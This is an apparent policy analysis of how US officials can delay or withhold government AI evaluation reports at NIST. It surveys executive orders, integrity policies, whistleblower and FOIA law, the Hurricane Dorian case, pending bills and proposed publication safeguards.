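On 23 May 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14303, which the White House's *Restoring Gold Standard Science* gives in full. The order requires agencies to follow nine principles, which include making research reproducible and transparent and accepting negative results as positive outcomes. Until they had written new integrity policies, agencies had to return to the ones in force on 19 January 2021, the day before Biden took office. The Department of the Interior went back to a policy from 2014.

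NIST had to reconsider its March 2024 text because it dates from the Biden years. According to SPARC, which campaigns for open access to research, NIST was updating its integrity programme to fit the order, so the current wording may differ.

The biggest change was in who judges violations. Each agency head must put a "senior appointee" in charge of the process. This can be a presidential appointee, someone acting in such a post, or a non-career member of the Senior Executive Service. The appointee can have scientific information corrected and refer employees for discipline. Unless a law requires otherwise, this process is the "sole and exclusive means" of handling alleged violations. The appointee may consult scientists when setting up the process but doesn't have to.

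The administration argued that officials had already politicised science under Biden. The order's main example is COVID-19 guidance on reopening schools, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention issued with edits from a teachers' union. It also criticises agencies for relying on worst-case projections about whales and the climate. In *President Donald J. Trump is Restoring Gold Standard Science in America* (2025), the White House promised that officials would no longer misuse science "to justify political ends". Ian Banks of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told the science policy news publisher AIP that scientific cultures resist change and that the order offered a way to change them.

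The schools example deserves some weight, because agencies already had integrity policies when the union made its edits. An appointee also answers to an elected president, and a career officer may be reluctant to rule against a colleague.

Scientists' groups objected mainly to what the order leaves out. *Executive Order ‘Restoring Gold Standard Science’* (2025), by FABBS, a federation of behavioural and brain science associations, points out that nothing in the order prevents political interference before findings are released. The order lets an appointee decide when findings need correcting. *Trump’s Scientific “Gold Standard” Sets Absurdly Low Bar* (2025), by PEER, a group that represents public employees, makes the same complaint about the guidance that followed in June.

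The critics have the better argument when the complaint is about appointees themselves. If an author alleged that the new administration had withheld the 2024 report, one of that administration's appointees would decide whether it had. The order does tell agencies to encourage open exchange and to protect employees from efforts to prevent consideration of "alternative scientific opinions". That could help an author whose manager disputes a result, but it doesn't help much if the manager never replies.

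The order also requires agency heads to release, "in a timely manner", the data and conclusions behind information that they expect to have a substantial effect on public policy or private decisions. A test of an American AI model that hospitals and banks use could easily qualify, and the requirement applies whether or not anyone has rejected a report.

The exceptions are wide, though. Agency heads decide for themselves which information matters enough, and they may protect national security and confidential business information. For work connected with national security, an agency head has "sole and exclusive discretion" over whether the order applies. Nobody can sue to enforce the duty, though an author could cite it to a manager.

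### The Commerce Department's new rules

In August 2025 the Department of Commerce (2025) sent the White House its plan for carrying out the order. The department's new policy, *Scientific Integrity* (2026), took effect on 19 August 2026 and replaced one dated five days before Trump's inauguration. It defines integrity as honesty, objectivity and transparency in conducting and communicating science. Unlike NIST's 2024 text, it does not ban delay or political suppression.

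The closest rule to such a ban is the definition of falsification, which includes omitting results so that research "is not accurately represented in the research record". A scientist could cite this definition against an official who deleted a model's worst score from a table. It is much less useful against an official who never released the table, because there is no published record that misrepresents the research.

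Bureaus such as NIST may keep their own policies if these don't conflict with the Commerce Department's policy or the executive order. NIST's ban on suppression could therefore survive, and it would matter more than before because the department no longer has a clear ban of its own. The department also kept its 2008 order on public communications, which protects research papers.

The Commerce Secretary chooses the department's integrity officer, who reports to the Deputy Secretary. If the Secretary doesn't choose one, the Deputy Secretary or a delegate does the job. Complaints about people who report directly to the Secretary or Deputy Secretary go to the department's inspector general.

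NIST normally handles its own cases, but suppose it refers one to the department on 1 March. The officer has 14 days to decide whether to investigate. A committee of five employees then has 120 days to investigate and another 30 to report, and the officer has seven days to make the final decision. Even if the officer appoints the committee without delay, the ruling could come as late as 19 August.

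A complaint should also name each person accused and include dates and supporting documents. A researcher whose report has stalled may not have this information.

### The Hurricane Dorian case

The Commerce Department's integrity rules had a very public test in September 2019. On 1 September, as Hurricane Dorian approached the United States, Trump tweeted that Alabama was among the states likely to be hit harder than expected. The National Weather Service office in Birmingham, Alabama, soon told the public, correctly, that the storm would not affect the state. The service belongs to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which, like NIST, is part of the Commerce Department. On 6 September NOAA issued an unsigned statement that criticised the Birmingham forecasters for speaking in absolute terms.

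NOAA's integrity policy applied to this sort of conduct. The Climate Science Legal Defense Fund describes a later version of the policy as covering the right to communicate findings without interference or censorship (CSLDF 2024).

NOAA asked the National Academy of Public Administration, a non-profit chartered by Congress, to investigate the complaints. In a June 2020 report, its panel found that Neil Jacobs, the acting head of NOAA, and Julie Kay Roberts, then a senior communications official, had each violated the policy by helping to prepare the statement without giving the Birmingham forecasters a say. The Commerce Department's inspector general investigated separately and concluded that department officials had led a flawed process after pressure from the White House.

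NOAA accepted the panel's findings but announced no punishment for Jacobs or Roberts. Jacobs ran the agency until January 2021. Trump later nominated him to lead NOAA again, and the Senate confirmed him in October 2025. In July 2025, NOAA put Stephen Volz, the career official who had overseen the integrity case, on leave. NOAA said the leave was unrelated to the case, and there is no proof of retaliation, but an official handling a future complaint about an appointee would have reason to be nervous.

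In comments to the White House, CSLDF and the Sabin Center (2021) argued that integrity policies had "done little to stop political interference". They cited a tracker that listed 343 reported anti-science actions by federal officials since the November 2016 election. Both organisations campaign on the subject, and the tracker counts reports, not proven violations. The Dorian case still supports their argument, because investigators confirmed a violation and the most senior person responsible later returned to the top job.

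The case was also easy to investigate because NOAA had published the statement on a known date, and anyone could compare it with the forecasts. If NOAA had persuaded the Birmingham office to say nothing about Alabama, there would have been no statement to investigate, and perhaps no complaint. The unpublished 2024 report is closer to that situation.

### Whistleblowers

Since 2012, the Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act has explicitly protected federal employees from retaliation, such as dismissal or demotion, for reporting censorship of research. The act defines censorship as an effort to distort, misrepresent or suppress research, analysis or technical information.

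The employee must also reasonably believe that the censorship breaks a law, rule or regulation, or involves gross mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Suppose an institute scientist finds that a widely used model gives dangerous medical advice, and a manager holds the report for eight months to avoid annoying the developer. The scientist would have a good argument that the delay endangers public safety. A scientist with a delayed paper on statistics would have to argue that the manager had abused authority, which is harder to show.

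The law can protect someone who reports a stalled document even if no one has formally rejected it. But it can't make NIST publish anything, and it doesn't let an employee give classified material or a company's trade secrets to a newspaper. The scientist could tell a journalist that the report exists and why it is late, but might have to leave out the evidence that would make the story convincing.

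People outside the government have less protection. NIST tells its staff that whistleblower law also covers employees of contractors and grant recipients. A separate statute covers these employees, and it has no clause on censorship of research. It protects disclosures to certain people, including members of Congress, inspectors general and the officials who oversee the contract, but not to the press.

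Many of the people who knew about the 2024 report probably didn't have even this protection. The testers were volunteers who won their places in a contest. The companies had lent their products, and a CRADA is legally neither an ordinary government contract nor a grant. NIST's agreement with Humane Intelligence isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether the non-profit's staff were covered. NIST couldn't dismiss any of these people, but it could stop working with them, which a small non-profit might fear just as much.

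### The Freedom of Information Act

Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone can ask a federal agency for its records. The agency normally has 20 working days to respond. If it misses the deadline, the requester can sue without waiting for an answer, which none of the other rules in this section allows.

Requesters can wait months for documents despite the deadlines. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*, Adam Marshall reports that the backlog of requests reached a record in the 2025 fiscal year. The Department of Education took an average of 171 days to complete even a simple request.

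Agencies may also withhold records under nine exemptions. Four of them matter most for AI reports.

| Exemption | What it protects | What it might cover in an unpublished NIST report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Properly classified information | Detailed instructions for an attack, if an official had classified them |
| 3 | Information that another law keeps secret | Data from a project under a CRADA |
| 4 | Confidential business information | Trade secrets of the companies whose products NIST tested |
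| 5 | Internal deliberation, legal advice and presidential communications | An unapproved draft of the whole report |

Exemption 5 of the Freedom of Information Act is the biggest obstacle to obtaining a withheld report. It protects officials' frank discussions before a decision, but not the final decision. In *US Fish and Wildlife Service v. Sierra Club* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that a draft can remain exempt even if the agency abandons it. An official can therefore keep a report a draft by leaving it in a queue, whereas rejecting it would create a decision that the public may be able to request.

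Courts generally require agencies to separate facts from opinions and advice, and to release the facts. NIST could probably withhold a reviewer's comment that the report would annoy the new Commerce Secretary, but it would find it harder to justify removing a table of test results.

### Protect Democracy's request

The best recent test of FOIA concerns the unpublished framework for testing AI models that the White House announced in August 2026. Protect Democracy, a non-profit that works against authoritarian government, requested it on 7 August. *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026), which the group sent to the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, asked for the framework's complete text. The group sent similar requests to the Treasury, the White House science office and the office of Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. It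 asked for faster handling because new models were coming out every few weeks.

Cairncross's office replied ten days later but did not grant faster handling or give a release date. Protect Democracy (2026) told the court in a declaration that it treated this reply as a denial and appealed the next day. A NIST author with a stalled report has no statute that supports treating a similar reply as a denial.

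The group sued all four agencies on 1 September, according to Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), the group wasn't asking for the classified benchmark or the threshold for testing. The complaint also cites Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), in which an unnamed official reportedly conceded that the material was unclassified but said that "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". FOIA does not exempt documents merely because officials would prefer not to release them.

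The science office responded quickly to the lawsuit by releasing 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that officials had blacked out nearly everything. The pages showed little except that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, and Ethan Klein, the government's chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions.

The two sides reached an agreement in September. In a joint report to the court on the 15th, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four subjects:

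- the framework's text
- the terms for companies joining GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse for software flaws
- the identity of the "trusted partners"
- the legal authority for both programmes

On 30 October Cairncross's office answered for all four agencies and refused to release anything. The Information reported that the refusal came despite the September agreement. But agreeing on which records to process doesn't commit an agency to releasing them, so the refusal didn't necessarily break the agreement.

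The government had to list the records it was withholding. The list covered 30 records totaling 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

| Records | Pages | Exemptions |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | 5 |
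| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The government's case for withholding the framework looks weak in places. The government told Protect Democracy that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", less than three months after the official's remark that the material was unclassified. Officials can classify a document after someone requests it, so the remark doesn't prove that the framework was still unclassified. Exemption 5 is for discussions inside the government, so it also seems a poor fit for a policy that the White House had called final and had gone over with AI companies. The government could reply that the 31 July version was still a draft.

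Its case for withholding the messages about trusted partners is stronger. It said the names came from confidential customer lists, which companies may have good reasons to protect. But it withheld every page of those messages too, saying it couldn't usefully separate anything for release. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these arguments by early November.

Within three months, Protect Democracy had still learned some details. The public now knows that the framework is seven pages long and dated the day before the deadline. The government listed only one record on its legal authority for the two programmes, a draft executive order, and none on the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE.

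A lawsuit over the 2024 report could produce a similar list. Even if NIST withheld every page, the list could give the date of the last draft and might include messages about releasing the report. NIST would find it hard to call the main findings secret, since dozens of testers and company representatives had been at CAMLIS. But someone first has to know that a report exists and request it, which isn't possible if the institute never announced the evaluation.

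## Proposed safeguards, tested against these cases

Of the bills on the institute, the one that has advanced furthest in Congress would write the institute into law but let its director decide whether to publish an evaluation. Two simpler changes would have helped more: a deadline for NIST to publish a report or refuse in writing, and contracts that let outside authors publish independently of NIST. Almost none of the proposals would have stopped NIST from rewriting the consortium's agreement, partly because elected officials are entitled to choose what an agency studies.

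### Bills to put the institute into law

No statute requires the institute to exist, so a Commerce Secretary could close it. H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would change that for five years. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 18 June 2026, nine days after the first report of the halt. The House science committee approved it unanimously a week later, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In November, AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) still listed that vote as the latest action.

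The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) requires the institute to evaluate American AI systems as well as those of foreign adversaries. But under a clause headed "Optional publication", the director "may" release the results, so the director could legally publish none of them.

Another clause would exempt information that a company gives the institute from FOIA and bar the institute from publishing it without the company's consent. This clearly protects a developer's code, but it is less clear whether it covers a test result that the institute could get only because the developer had lent it an unreleased model. If it does, the clause could make matters worse by letting developers keep such results secret indefinitely.

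Congress could create a duty to publish by changing "may" to "shall" and adding exceptions. The clause might require the director to publish every evaluation of a released model, cut only what would help an attacker, and say what was cut.

At least three other proposals would establish the institute by law:

- The Future of AI Innovation Act, from two Republican and two Democratic senators, went to the Senate commerce committee on 26 February 2026, as the U.S. Senate's *S. 3952* (2026) records. The Office of Senator Young (2026) emphasises voluntary standards and new places to test AI.
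- The American Leadership in AI Act, from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, has been in committee since 27 April, according to BillTrack50 (2026).
- The Great American AI Act, which Obernolte drafted with the Democrat Lori Trahan, would authorise $100 million a year for three years, FedScoop reports. It was still a discussion draft in June.

CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reports that some House Democrats wanted to delay the September recess until Congress passed AI safeguards. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then will lapse.

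### The Scientific Integrity Act

Paul Tonko, a New York Democrat, introduced the Scientific Integrity Act on 6 February 2025 with many co-sponsors, nearly all Democrats. In *Newly Introduced Scientific Integrity Act Would Safeguard Federal Science* (2025), the Union of Concerned Scientists supports the bill as protection against officials of any party. The official record, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Scientific Integrity Act* (2025), lists no action after 6 February.

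Supporters want a statute because an administration can rewrite a policy. The Office of Representative Tonko (2025) pointed out that Trump had already rescinded Biden's directive on scientific integrity. The argument became stronger in September 2026, when *Science Agencies Pull ‘Political Interference’ Protections From Scientific Integrity Policies* (McKenzie, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department and the National Science Foundation had removed references to political interference from their policies.

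The most useful part of Tonko's House bill, *H.R. 1106* (2025), is its ban on "delaying without scientific merit". NIST's own policy forbids "unreasonable delay", which leaves an investigator to decide what is reasonable. Under the bill, an official would need a scientific reason for a delay, and nobody would have to prove a political motive. The wording may be too strict, because the lawyers who held up the 2022 encryption report apparently had no scientific reason either.

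The bill would also put a career employee in charge of integrity cases, in place of the appointee that Trump's May 2025 order requires. If someone overruled that employee outside the normal appeals process, the head of the agency would have 30 days to tell Congress. Outside partners and volunteers, including the testers at CAMLIS, could report violations.

Its main weakness is that the White House science office would have to approve each agency's policy. An administration that disliked the law could therefore press for the weakest policy the text allowed.

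### A deadline, and a reason in writing

Neither H.R. 9363 nor the Scientific Integrity Act sets a deadline for an agency to release a finished report, so an official could still withhold one by doing nothing.

A rule could give NIST 60 days from the day an author submits a report to publish it or send the author a signed refusal with the reason. If NIST did neither, the author could publish. If the 2024 report had been submitted under this rule on 2 January 2025, the deadline would have fallen on 3 March, six weeks after the inauguration. Waiting for the new administration would no longer have been enough to block the report, because one of Trump's officials would have had to sign the refusal. That official might have preferred to publish. If not, the authors could have appealed the refusal and journalists could have requested a copy.

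Sixty days is too long for some evaluations. The institute published its assessment of GLM-5.2 nine days after finishing it, and a rule for released models could reasonably allow 30 days.

Managers could still get around the deadline by telling authors not to submit. NIST could make this harder by keeping a public list of the studies it has started, with expected dates. The Bureau of Labor Statistics announces in advance when each jobs report will appear, so people notice if one is missing. For secret tests of unreleased models, NIST could send the list to the relevant committees of Congress instead.

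### Who checks a claim about security?

A security-only review would let officials cut only dangerous material. For each cut, the published version would include a note telling readers how much was removed and roughly why, such as "two pages removed because they describe a flaw that the owner hasn't repaired".

Officials could abuse this by calling everything dangerous. When Protect Democracy sued for the AI testing framework, the government withheld all 60 pages it had found. A second reader with a security clearance should therefore be able to overrule a cut.

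The Commerce Department's inspector general could do this work, or at least investigate complaints about it. Inspectors general are supposed to be independent, but the president can dismiss them. According to a fact sheet from the Office of Representative Tonko (2025), the administration removed more than a dozen in the first weeks of 2025. The Commerce inspector general also has no authority over the White House.

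Another possible safeguard is testing by outside scientists. A memo in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centres test models against the classified benchmark from Executive Order 14409. These centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, work for the government but are not part of it, and many of their staff have security clearances. The memo mainly objects that the director of the NSA both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it.

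The plan would make the testing more reliable, but the public would learn nothing from it, because the centres' results would be classified and the NSA's director would still make the final decision. However, the centres' staff could also check proposed cuts to public reports, which would cost far less than the memo's estimate of $30 million to $75 million for the first year of testing.

### A fixed term for the director

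H.R. 9363 requires the Commerce Secretary to appoint a director within three months but sets no term. A term of, say, five years, with dismissal only for misconduct, would make it harder to punish a director for publishing an unwelcome report.

A fixed term for the institute's director would probably be a weak protection. The commissioner of labor statistics has a four-year term, but Trump fired the commissioner in August 2025 after a poor jobs report. The Supreme Court has also become less sympathetic to limits on dismissal. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) counts *Slaughter*, a case about the firing of a federal trade commissioner, among the rulings that have constrained agencies' independence. The institute's director is a more junior official, so the courts might allow that job more protection.

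A fixed term wouldn't have kept Chris Fall, who resigned. According to Mitchell, the department replaced Collin Burns while he was still being onboarded, so a fixed term might have protected him, but only if it had already begun.

### Ways around a single gatekeeper

All these safeguards are meant to make the government release its own work. It may be easier to make sure that someone else also has the right to publish.

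NIST's contracts could give an outside partner the right to publish its own account 60 days after sending NIST a draft. The partner would leave out trade secrets and unfixed flaws, and wouldn't use NIST's name to endorse its conclusions. The CAMLIS testers apparently helped write the 2024 report, as *unofficial publication* suggests, so they probably had enough material to publish without the agency. They may already have had the right to do so, but the contract isn't public.

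The British AI Security Institute offers another route to publication. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI gave it test models without guardrails and unreleased versions of its safeguards in 2025, and Anthropic gave both American and British government researchers access to its systems. British testers can therefore have their own results, which an order to the American institute doesn't cover. H.R. 9363 would expressly let the two institutes share information and work together. British ministers could also withhold a report, but both institutes would be silenced only if both governments wanted that at the same time.

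Britain can't publish everything it knows. A developer may insist on confidentiality, and American officials may stop sharing their results if they expect Britain to publish them.

The most ambitious plan is the clearinghouse that Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh proposed for the Federation of American Scientists on 28 September 2026. It would accredit private auditors and assign one to each developer that joined, so that developers couldn't choose lenient auditors. Developers would join voluntarily and pay fees. Garcia and Siegel Singh compare this to not letting car manufacturers run their own crash tests.

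None of the plan's four recommendations would create a duty to publish. The clearinghouse would also be a federal body, although the plan predicts that partisan influence on federal agencies will increase. An official who couldn't stop an auditor's report might still threaten the auditor's accreditation.

Tech Policy Press's *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* would keep the money further from the government, in an independently run fund with its own rules on who qualifies as an assessor. But those assessors would probably see only what companies chose to show them, whereas federal auditors could see classified evidence.

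### What OpenAI asked for

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) came out on 2 June, the day Trump signed the executive order that preceded the halt. It proposed that Congress make the institute permanent and increase its funding, and that the institute's director report to a Cabinet-level official. Once the institute was ready, the most capable models would need an evaluation before release. The institute could recommend changes but not block a model, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model.

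SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) points out that OpenAI preferred civilian scientists, whereas the White House had just given the NSA the leading role.

OpenAI's proposal would require developers, not the institute, to disclose the findings and explain how they had responded. A White House order to the institute wouldn't stop a company from publishing if the law required it, an advantage OpenAI may not have intended. But the company would be describing its own test results. Congress could fix this by requiring it to publish the institute's summary unchanged.

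The company also stood to gain from its plan, which would replace state laws on the same risks with a single federal one. California's law is already in force and carries penalties. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) warns that Congress could cancel the state laws years before the institute could do the new job the plan gives it. Khan also objects that developers would decide what to cut from their own safety reports, and suggests giving a regulator the uncut versions.

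The institute would develop some of its methods with the companies it measures, which could help OpenAI and its largest competitors shape the tests that smaller companies would later have to pass. A stronger institute might still be a good idea, but Congress shouldn't treat the three parts of OpenAI's offer (a stronger institute, no power to block models, and no state laws) as inseparable. Khan notes that eight days later, Anthropic proposed a system in which the government could block a model that failed.

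### The safeguards and the four cases

In the table, a safeguard counts as helpful if it would have gotten the work published or forced an official to give a reason on the record.

| Safeguard | 2024 report | Lane paper | March 2025 agreement | June 2026 halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9363 as drafted | No | No | No | No |
| Duty to publish evaluations | Only if it covered all of NIST | No | No | Yes, for released models |
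| Scientific Integrity Act | Probably | Delay, not wording | No | Partly |
| Deadline with written refusal | Yes | Delay, not wording | No | Partly |
| Security-only review | Yes | Delay, not wording | No | Yes |
| Inspector general or outside panel | Afterwards | Afterwards | No | Partly |
| Fixed term for the director | No | No | No | Slightly |
| Publication rights for outside authors | Yes | Yes | No | No |
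| Joint publication with Britain | No | No | No | Partly |
| Independent clearinghouse | No | No | Perhaps | Partly |
| OpenAI's disclosure rule | No | No | No | Partly |

**The 2024 report.** The CAMLIS exercise belonged to NIST's ARIA programme, so a duty that covered only the institute's evaluations might not have applied to it. A clearinghouse could have repeated the attacks on the four products, but the testers' comments on NIST AI 600-1 would have remained unpublished. OpenAI's rule would cover only the most capable models, so it would exclude most of what the CAMLIS team tested. Security review gets a "yes" because even a cautious reviewer would have had little reason to cut those comments. An inspector general could have found out who held the report, but probably too late to help companies still using the same models.

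If a 60-day deadline for Julia Lane's paper had run from 30 November 2024, NIST would have had to act by 29 January 2025, about a year before it published the new version. But no deadline or security rule would have stopped a reviewer from suggesting "less error-prone" in place of "more equitable" and calling it editing. A deadline could even add to the pressure, because an author who fears a refusal may accept the edits. The Scientific Integrity Act bans altering findings, but Lane's paper mostly describes methods. Publication by the author did work, because from June 2025 anyone could read Lane's own text, and later compare it with NIST's.

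**The March 2025 agreement.** Most entries in this column are "no" because there was no finished work to release. A clearinghouse could accredit auditors who test for unfair treatment, if someone were willing to pay them. The best remedy for a dropped topic is for Congress to order the work. Roll Call reports that on the day the House science committee approved H.R. 9363, it also approved a bill directing NIST to support research and standards on the origin of digital content. That bill would restore by law much of the provenance work that the agreement left out. Nobody on the committee seems to have offered a similar bill on fairness.

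If there had been a deadline, one blanket instruction would not have been enough for the June 2026 halt, because officials would have had to refuse each report separately. They could still have written "national security" every time, so the deadline works better with a security-only review. The Scientific Integrity Act would more clearly bind the NIST managers who carried out the order than the White House officials who reportedly gave it. A fixed term would have made it safer for the director to object, but wouldn't have let the director overrule the White House. Rights for outside authors wouldn't have helped because the institute's own staff write most of its evaluations.

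The joint assessment of Kimi K3 shows that the British route can work during the halt, at least for a Chinese model.

### Should elected officials have the last word?

Voters can remove a president but not a NIST scientist. If NIST publishes a report that ruins a company's sales or angers an ally, the president takes much of the blame, so the president's appointees have a fair claim to see it first. Scientists also make choices that aren't purely technical, such as which tests to use when comparing DeepSeek's models with American ones. An agency with a guaranteed right to publish could push a policy while claiming that it was only reporting measurements.

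These are good reasons to let officials choose research topics, decide what the government recommends and publish their disagreement next to a report, but not to let them hide results, because voters need results to judge the officials. Trump has asked AI companies to police themselves, and voters can learn little about whether the companies are doing so if the officials responsible for that policy can withhold the test results. A signed refusal to publish would strengthen democratic control, since voters would know who made the decision.

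The objection is stronger against private auditors, whom voters can't remove even indirectly. OpenAI's own paper says democratic governments must ultimately set the rules. Auditors who only publish measurements don't interfere with that, but a clearinghouse that decided which risks count as serious would be making policy.

### Danger, access and money

Some findings are dangerous, alone or in combination, so any duty to publish needs an exception. A security-only review with a second reader would limit that exception to specific passages.

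A duty to publish might also reduce the institute's access to models. American developers lend it unreleased models voluntarily, and a company that expected a bad report could stop. The institute and the officials who rely on it would then know less than they do now. Congress could reduce this risk by limiting the duty to released models, which the institute can test without a developer's help, and by giving developers two weeks to correct errors and repair flaws. Congress could also give developers a commercial reason to cooperate by adopting OpenAI's suggestion that federal agencies shouldn't use advanced models that haven't had a recognised safety evaluation.

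If evaluations were compulsory, developers could no longer threaten to withdraw, but this would end the voluntary system that the administration has chosen and H.R. 9363 provides for. Developers would probably be somewhat less candid either way. A developer that knows the public will read the results may hand over what the law requires and keep its most worrying internal findings to itself.

Finally, officials can ignore a statute or Congress can fail to fund it. H.R. 9363 would authorise $20 million a year, twice the institute's 2026 allocation, but a later spending bill would have to provide the money. Obernolte called the sum "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. The Federation of American Scientists memo estimates operating costs of $20 million to $50 million for a research centre doing 15 to 30 evaluations a year.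 An underfunded institute could test fewer models and still comply with a duty to publish.

A law is still harder to undo than a policy. It works best if people outside the government can sue to enforce it, as they can with FOIA, and a duty to publish could include the same right. Publication rights in a contract need no new money and no official's signature, though a small non-profit that used them against NIST's wishes might not get another contract.
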